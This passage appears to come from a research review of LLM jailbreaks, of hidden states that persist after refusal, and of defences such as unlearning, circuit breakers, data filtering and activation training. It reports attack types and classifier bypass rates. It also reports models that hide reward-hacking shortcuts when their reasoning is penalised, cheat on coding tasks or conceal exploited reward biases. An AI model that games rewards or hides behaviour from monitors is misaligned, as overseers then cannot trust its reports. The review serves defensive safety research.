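| Assigning the model a persona | Strong | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

"Lifting a block" describes the persona attack fairly well, but not the disguised request, which the model apparently didn't classify as harmful. The rewording attack is harder to explain. The model complied even though the refusal signal was active, so that signal evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

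The harm signal returned while the models wrote their answers, strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and moderately for the disguised request. Some of this recovery is expected, because by then the models were reading their own harmful text. *HARC* also measured the signal at the token where it peaked for each kind of attack, which makes the recovery look stronger than it would on average.

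For roleplay, there is causal evidence. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. They took the average difference between the hidden states of the two groups, first without the roleplay ($r$) and then with it ($\delta$), and calculated how much of the original distinction remained:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

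A value near 1 means the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as strongly as before. The distinction remained strong over the words of the request but weakened at the tokens just before the answer. Adding the missing difference back at those tokens restored refusals. So the model still distinguished harmful requests, but this information had less influence where the answer began. Kwon found a similar pattern when an attack supplied the start of the reply.

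None of these studies shows that a jailbreak releases an answer the model had already worked out. They measure whether the model recognises harm, not how much of an answer it has worked out.

### How accurate are the recovered answers?

An attack can end a refusal and still produce a poor answer. To measure this, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in biology and mathematics. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak and compared accuracy with that of the original model. If $A_0$ is the original accuracy and $A_J$ the accuracy on questions that the jailbroken model answers, the jailbreak tax is

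$$T = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

The tax varied greatly between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 percent of a set of school maths problems. The attack with the highest tax, about 91 percent, would leave it solving only about 8 percent of the problems it answered. Fine-tuning the model to answer again barely reduced its accuracy, so its ability had survived the refusal training, and the attack itself caused the loss. Translating the questions into other languages also lowered accuracy, by more than 40 percent on the hardest maths problems, so abilities, like refusals, don't always carry over fully to a new setting.

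Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found the opposite in Anthropic's models. Across 28 jailbreaks and five scientific tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent when reasoning at maximum effort.

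The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the text, and stronger models decoded it better. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues checked, decoding success correlated with accuracy at 0.79. The two studies also measured different things. Nikolić and colleagues used questions that the model had been refusing, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy on the same test questions with and without a jailbreak. Their newer figures therefore show how much the attack reduces accuracy, rather than how much of a refused answer comes back.

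Jailbreaks impaired reasoning more than recall. Averaged across models, accuracy fell by 21.8 percent on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on the one that demanded the least. Jailbreaks that added more text also reduced accuracy more, so load may weaken a model's ability to answer as well as its ability to refuse. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell by 40 percent on average, so multiple-choice results may understate the loss on longer tasks.

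Developers can't count on jailbreaks to make a model much less capable. One automated attack got past Anthropic's separate safety classifiers 92 to 100 percent of the time on 25 harmful prompts and lowered accuracy by less than 5 percent. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on a loss of ability to argue that a powerful model is safe.

### From persistence to risk

For persistent content to create a risk, several things must hold:

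1. The content is present, either as stored knowledge or as something the model can work out.
2. The model can use it to produce an answer.
3. Someone with a given level of access can remove the block.
4. The resulting answer is accurate enough to be useful.

Writing these conditions as $C$, $U$, $B$ and $A$, the chance that all of them hold is

$$P(C)\,P(U \mid C)\,P(B \mid C, U)\,P(A \mid C, U, B)$$

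Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first two factors are each 0.9. If a user has a 10 percent chance of getting past the block and the answer is then accurate 70 percent of the time, the product of all four factors is about 6 percent. If those chances are 95 and 90 percent instead, the product is about 69 percent. We therefore can't infer much about risk just from a probe that finds refused knowledge, because the probe bears only on the first factor.

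The first two conditions are much the same for everyone, since they depend on the model. The last two depend heavily on access:

| | User of a hosted model | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to remove the block | Prompts, and sometimes fine-tuning through the provider | Prompts, unrestricted fine-tuning and direct changes to hidden states |
| Further barriers | Classifiers, monitoring and account bans | None that the holder can't switch off |
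| Accuracy afterwards | Depends on the attack and the model | Close to the original after suitable fine-tuning |

A hosted provider can also limit how often someone tries. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would give

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Banning users after the third attempt would keep the figure at 27 percent, but nobody can impose such a limit on a person running the model on their own computer. Directly changing the hidden states has drawbacks, however, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found when they deleted a refusal direction in reasoning models.

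The persistence of harm recognition can also help a provider catch harmful requests. As Kwon points out, an attack that acts only on the reply can't alter what a monitor reads from the prompt. A monitor that reads only the prompt might miss a disguised request, but one that reads hidden states during the answer could still catch it if the recovery reported in *HARC* is reliable enough.

Fine-tuning services fall between the two kinds of access because customers can change a model's weights without holding them. Customers upload examples, and the provider trains and hosts the resulting model. Zhang and colleagues warn that a provider that screens only for harmful examples may let through harmless ones that weaken refusal. The provider therefore has to test the model again after training, though it can keep its classifiers and monitoring in place.

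## Can training remove the processing and not only block the output?

Developers could rely less on monitoring if training took dangerous content out of a model instead of blocking it. Researchers have tried several methods, and not all of them aim at removal:

| Method | What it changes | Does it aim to remove the content? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | The probability of unwanted text | Yes |
| Circuit breakers | Hidden states on unwanted text | Yes, by scrambling it |
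| Filtered pretraining | The text a model learns from | Yes, by never teaching it |
| Fail-closed alignment | The number of routes to a refusal | No |
| Activation consistency training | Hidden states just before the reply | No |

### Telling removal from hiding

Suppose a model stops answering questions about knife makers after further training. It may have lost the facts or only stopped giving them. If a probe still finds the facts, the model has kept them, but a probe can also miss facts that are there. An attack that fails to recover the facts is also inconclusive, because the attack may just be a poor one.

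Relearning is more informative, provided that there is a comparison model that never saw the facts. People relearn a list they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it, and psychologists call the difference savings. For language models, let $n$ be the number of training steps that each model needs to reach some score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{treated}}}{n_{\text{naive}}}$$

Suppose the naive model needs 1,000 steps. If the treated model needs 950, $S$ is 0.05 and the treatment removed most of the facts. If it needs 50, $S$ is 0.95 and the facts were still in the model.

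Retraining also teaches the facts, which blurs the result. A cleaner version retrains both models on half of the facts and tests them on the other half, choosing facts that can't be inferred from one another. With $A$ for accuracy on the untaught half, the share that the treatment only hid is

$$H = \frac{A_{\text{treated}} - A_{\text{naive}}}{A_{\text{before treatment}} - A_{\text{naive}}}$$

Suppose the model scored 90 percent before treatment, and the naive model scores 26 percent, about chance for four options. A treated model that returns to 80 percent has $H = 54/64$, or 0.84. One that reaches only 28 percent has $H = 2/64$, or 0.03.

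### Unlearning and circuit breakers

The simplest form of unlearning makes unwanted text less probable while keeping other text probable. With $\lambda$ to balance the two aims, training lowers

$$\log P(\text{unwanted text}) - \lambda \log P(\text{other text})$$

This objective doesn't require the model to lose any knowledge. A small change near the output that lowers the scores of the right words would satisfy it, which is what the late-suppression hypothesis describes. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), call such a change a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from earlier work that further training can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps.

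Circuit breakers, which date from 2024, go deeper. They act on hidden states at several layers, with one term for harmful text and one for ordinary text. If $h$ is the new hidden state and $h^0$ the original one, training lowers

$$\max\big(0, \cos(h, h^0)\big) \;\text{ on harmful text}, \qquad \lVert h - h^0 \rVert \;\text{ on ordinary text}$$

The first term pushes the state for harmful text until it is perpendicular to what it was, so that later layers can't process the text as before. Probes are a poor test of circuit breakers because the training aims to erase whatever a linear probe could read. A probe's failure therefore shows little more than that the training met its target.

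O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breakers at six layers, from layer 5 to layer 30, in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the models on biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The circuit breakers worked well against ordinary questions and attacks through the prompt. The researchers then trained the models further on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles that they chose as unrelated to the subject, and the circuit breakers rapidly stopped working.

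This is strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed, because unrelated articles could hardly have taught the models the answers. It also shows that a safeguard can change processing from the early layers onward, instead of only blocking the output late, and still be easy to reverse. A variant that also trains the model against disturbances to its hidden states was no harder to reverse.

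### Leaving the material out

If a model never learns something, there is no knowledge to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed text on the sensitive parts of biology from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version of the filter discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.4 percent of those in the main stage of pretraining. The milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents from the final stage and kept about half of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

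The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, where chance is 25. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test in which the model never sees the options together, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the subject, with up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. If a filtered model needs over 10,000 steps and the other models need under 1,000, then $S$ is above 0.9 for the other models, meaning that more than nine-tenths of the learning was already done. Training on WikiText left the filtered models'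 scores unchanged.

The true figure for $S$ is probably somewhat lower. The filter was deliberately broad and must have removed a good deal of harmless biology. A filtered model therefore has to learn background that an unlearned model still has, so it would learn more slowly than the unlearned model even if the latter had really lost the dangerous facts. The WikiText result doesn't have this problem.

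Filtered models lacked the knowledge but could still process the subject. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the models used it and did well. Models with both filtering and circuit breakers resisted answering even when given the passage, but no defence withstood further training combined with a passage in the prompt.

Teaching the filtered models false information in place of the missing facts didn't help either. The researchers rewrote the sensitive texts with errors and added them to the training data, but this often raised the models' test scores. They suspect the rewritten texts made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. A higher score after retraining may therefore come from better guessing rather than recovered knowledge.

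### More than one route to a refusal

Removing knowledge suits a few narrow subjects, but many harmful requests draw on knowledge that a useful model needs. For these requests, developers have to make the refusal itself harder to break. Arditi and colleagues found that deleting one direction from the hidden states can stop a model from refusing. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) calls this kind of safeguard "fail-open" because the model complies when one part fails.

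Their method works in rounds. In round $k$, it searches for a direction whose deletion stops the model from refusing, and adds it to the directions from earlier rounds. It then deletes all of them at once, at every layer and token:

$$\tilde h = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

Here the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the $k$ directions. For harmful requests, training replaces $h$ with $\tilde h$ and teaches the model to refuse, so the model has to learn to refuse without using those directions. For harmless requests, training leaves $h$ unchanged and keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

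Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds on five models and tested them with six kinds of jailbreak, three of which adapt to the defended model. Averaged over models and attacks, the success rate fell from about 28 percent to 1.6 percent. With four other defences, it was between 2.1 and 11.1 percent. The difference between 1.6 and 2.1 percent is too small to be reliable, but models with the 2.1 percent defence answered only 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with 88.5 percent under Coalson and Hong's method. The exception was a jailbreak that still succeeded against Gemma-2-9B 21.5 percent of the time.

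To test whether the routes are separate, Coalson and Hong deleted all ten directions from a trained Llama-3-8B. Harmful answers rose only from 0 to 1 percent. They rose to 97 percent in a version trained with only the newest direction deleted in each round, so deleting the directions together during training matters. The 1 percent figure itself is less surprising, because the last training round deleted the same ten directions. It is also weaker evidence about what would happen if someone deleted a new direction found after training.

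Only the first five directions responded clearly to harmful requests, and none of the jailbreaks suppressed all five completely. The last five were almost inactive. Coalson and Hong think that refusal may by then have moved into forms that a single direction can't capture.

None of this training removes the model's ability to produce the content it refuses to provide. The training is designed to preserve the model's other abilities and doesn't change its stored knowledge, so a relearning test would measure only how long the refusals last.

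### Making a manipulated prompt look like a clean one

Some jailbreaks work by changing how a model reads a request. Activation consistency training is meant to undo that change. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) applied it to five reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. Each training example pairs a clean prompt with a manipulated version of it. For a jailbreak, the clean prompt is the harmful request in plain words. For a prompt injection, it is the user's task without the planted instruction.

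The two prompts share little text, but both end in the same few marker tokens, typically about six, just before the model begins to write. Training lowers the distance between the hidden states at those tokens, with $h^0$ from a frozen copy of the original model:

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{shared ending}} \big\lVert h_\ell^{(t)}(\text{manipulated}) - h_\ell^{0,(t)}(\text{clean}) \big\rVert^2$$

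The sum runs over every layer, so this safeguard applies to early layers as well as late ones. If the distance reached zero, the model would give the same probabilities for the first token of its reply as it does for the clean prompt. Later tokens could still differ, because they can attend to the manipulated text, and the training doesn't constrain that text's hidden states. The model therefore still processes a planted instruction, but begins its reply almost as if the instruction weren't there.

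The researchers compared activation training with training on outputs, which teaches the model to write the same reasoning and answer for both prompts. Both methods did well against fixed jailbreaks, and activation training kept the jailbreaks' success rate at or below 4 percent in four of the five models. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. These attackers broke the undefended models nearly every time but had almost no success against three of the models with activation training. Training on outputs was a much less reliable defense against them.

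Results for prompt injection were more mixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, one set of fixed attacks succeeded 29.6 percent of the time after activation training and 4.4 percent after output training. The order reversed against the adaptive attacker, which succeeded 37.0 percent of the time after activation training and 57.4 percent after output training. The method that does better against fixed attacks therefore may not do better against adaptive ones, which matter more. Neither method protected a small Gemma 4 model from adaptive injections.

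In one test, the researchers replaced a defended model's written reasoning with an undefended model's reasoning in favor of complying. Models with output training often followed the replacement and gave a harmful answer, while those with activation training continued to refuse. This suggests that activation training determines the refusal before the reasoning starts, unlike in the reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied.

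The same safeguard was easy to undo by changing the model's hidden states. The average difference between the trained and original models' hidden states gives one direction per layer. Adding these directions to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting them from the trained model restored compliance with most jailbreaks. The harmful ability was still there, suppressed by a nearly linear shift. In Coalson and Hong's terms, the safeguard is fail-open for anyone who can change the hidden states. Shah and colleagues say they don't know how well the protection would survive further training.

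### Training what a model says

Another approach trains only the model's output, without targeting its hidden states or knowledge. Two results conflict on whether this changes anything inside the model.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes counterfactual reflection training. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, teaching it to say something different when asked should change how it reasons even when nobody asks. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks and asked it to reflect, for instance on the most honest thing it could do. The model wrote these reflections with a sample of principles from Anthropic's constitution in its context. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to write the same reflections without them, but never trained it on how to continue the tasks.

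Two tests measured dishonesty from 0 to 1, and neither asked for reflection. In one, the model had to report on work in which an agent had planted a software bug and passed it off as a discovery. In the other, its instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden aim of deceiving users. The researchers also deleted the J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training.

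| Test | Original model | After training | Original, words deleted | After training, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aim | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Training changed behaviour that it had never directly rewarded. On the fabricated bug, deleting the words from the J-space shrank the gap between the models from 0.18 to 0.03, so the change depended almost wholly on the J-space's new content. On the hidden aim, the deletion made the original model worse too, and the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. About three-quarters of that improvement therefore survived and must have another basis.

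Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the opposite result. In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of words about shortcuts fell by 61 percent over the run, while solution features associated with shortcuts rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The wording stayed about the same in a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, so the penalty was probably the cause.

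Judging by the features of its solutions, the model took about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, so the 61 percent does not mean that it took fewer. Out of those totals, the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. The features are only a rough guide to the true count, but on this estimate, the penalty mostly changed how the model described its shortcuts and whether it mentioned them.

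Both results make sense once one asks what else the training rewarded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.6 on average, and mentioning a shortcut costs 0.5:

| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 |

Under the penalty, honest work earns more reward than a shortcut the model writes down, but a shortcut it doesn't write down earns more than either. Reflection training rewarded only the reflection, so it left no competing incentive to deceive. It also added content that the model could use, whereas the penalty removed words from one place without changing the reason for the behaviour. The penalty might have worked as intended if the model had been unable to take a shortcut without writing it down first.

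### Using what persists

Content that remains inside a model can also help the defender. A monitor that detects harm from a model's hidden states needs little extra computation, because the model has already produced those states. Kwon's probe, for instance, still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones when the model answered them.

Even a monitor that separates harmful from harmless requests well can make many errors in a deployed system, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags are right. A provider could pass the flagged requests to a slower, more accurate classifier, though this works only if the two systems make different mistakes. If the classifier cleared 99 percent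 of the false alarms and kept 95 percent of the real cases, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests would remain.

Attackers can also adapt to a monitor they know about, as Wen and colleagues found with their injection detector. A disguised request may show little sign of harm until the model starts to answer.

Activation consistency training should make monitoring easier, though nobody seems to have tested this. After the training, a disguised request produces nearly the same hidden states at the end of the prompt as the plain request does. Circuit breakers could make monitoring harder by scrambling the hidden states a monitor was trained on, unless the scrambling is easy to detect.

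Hidden states can also reveal what remains after safety training. *Verbalizable Representations* examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and, after safety training, behaved well in chat but not as a coding agent. The J-lens still showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of the model's replies to ordinary coding requests, though less strongly than before the safety training, and showed almost none in a clean comparison model. In a second model, which had learned to exploit biases in its training rewards and conceal this, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" even for unrelated questions, while the logit lens showed neither. But the researchers chose which words to count knowing what each model was hiding. An auditor without that knowledge would have to search a much longer list and would get more false alarms.

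If a developer penalised the model in training whenever the monitor detected harm, the model could learn to represent the same content in a form that the monitor misses, as the result of Google's accidental penalty suggests. The developer would then lose the warning without removing the harm.
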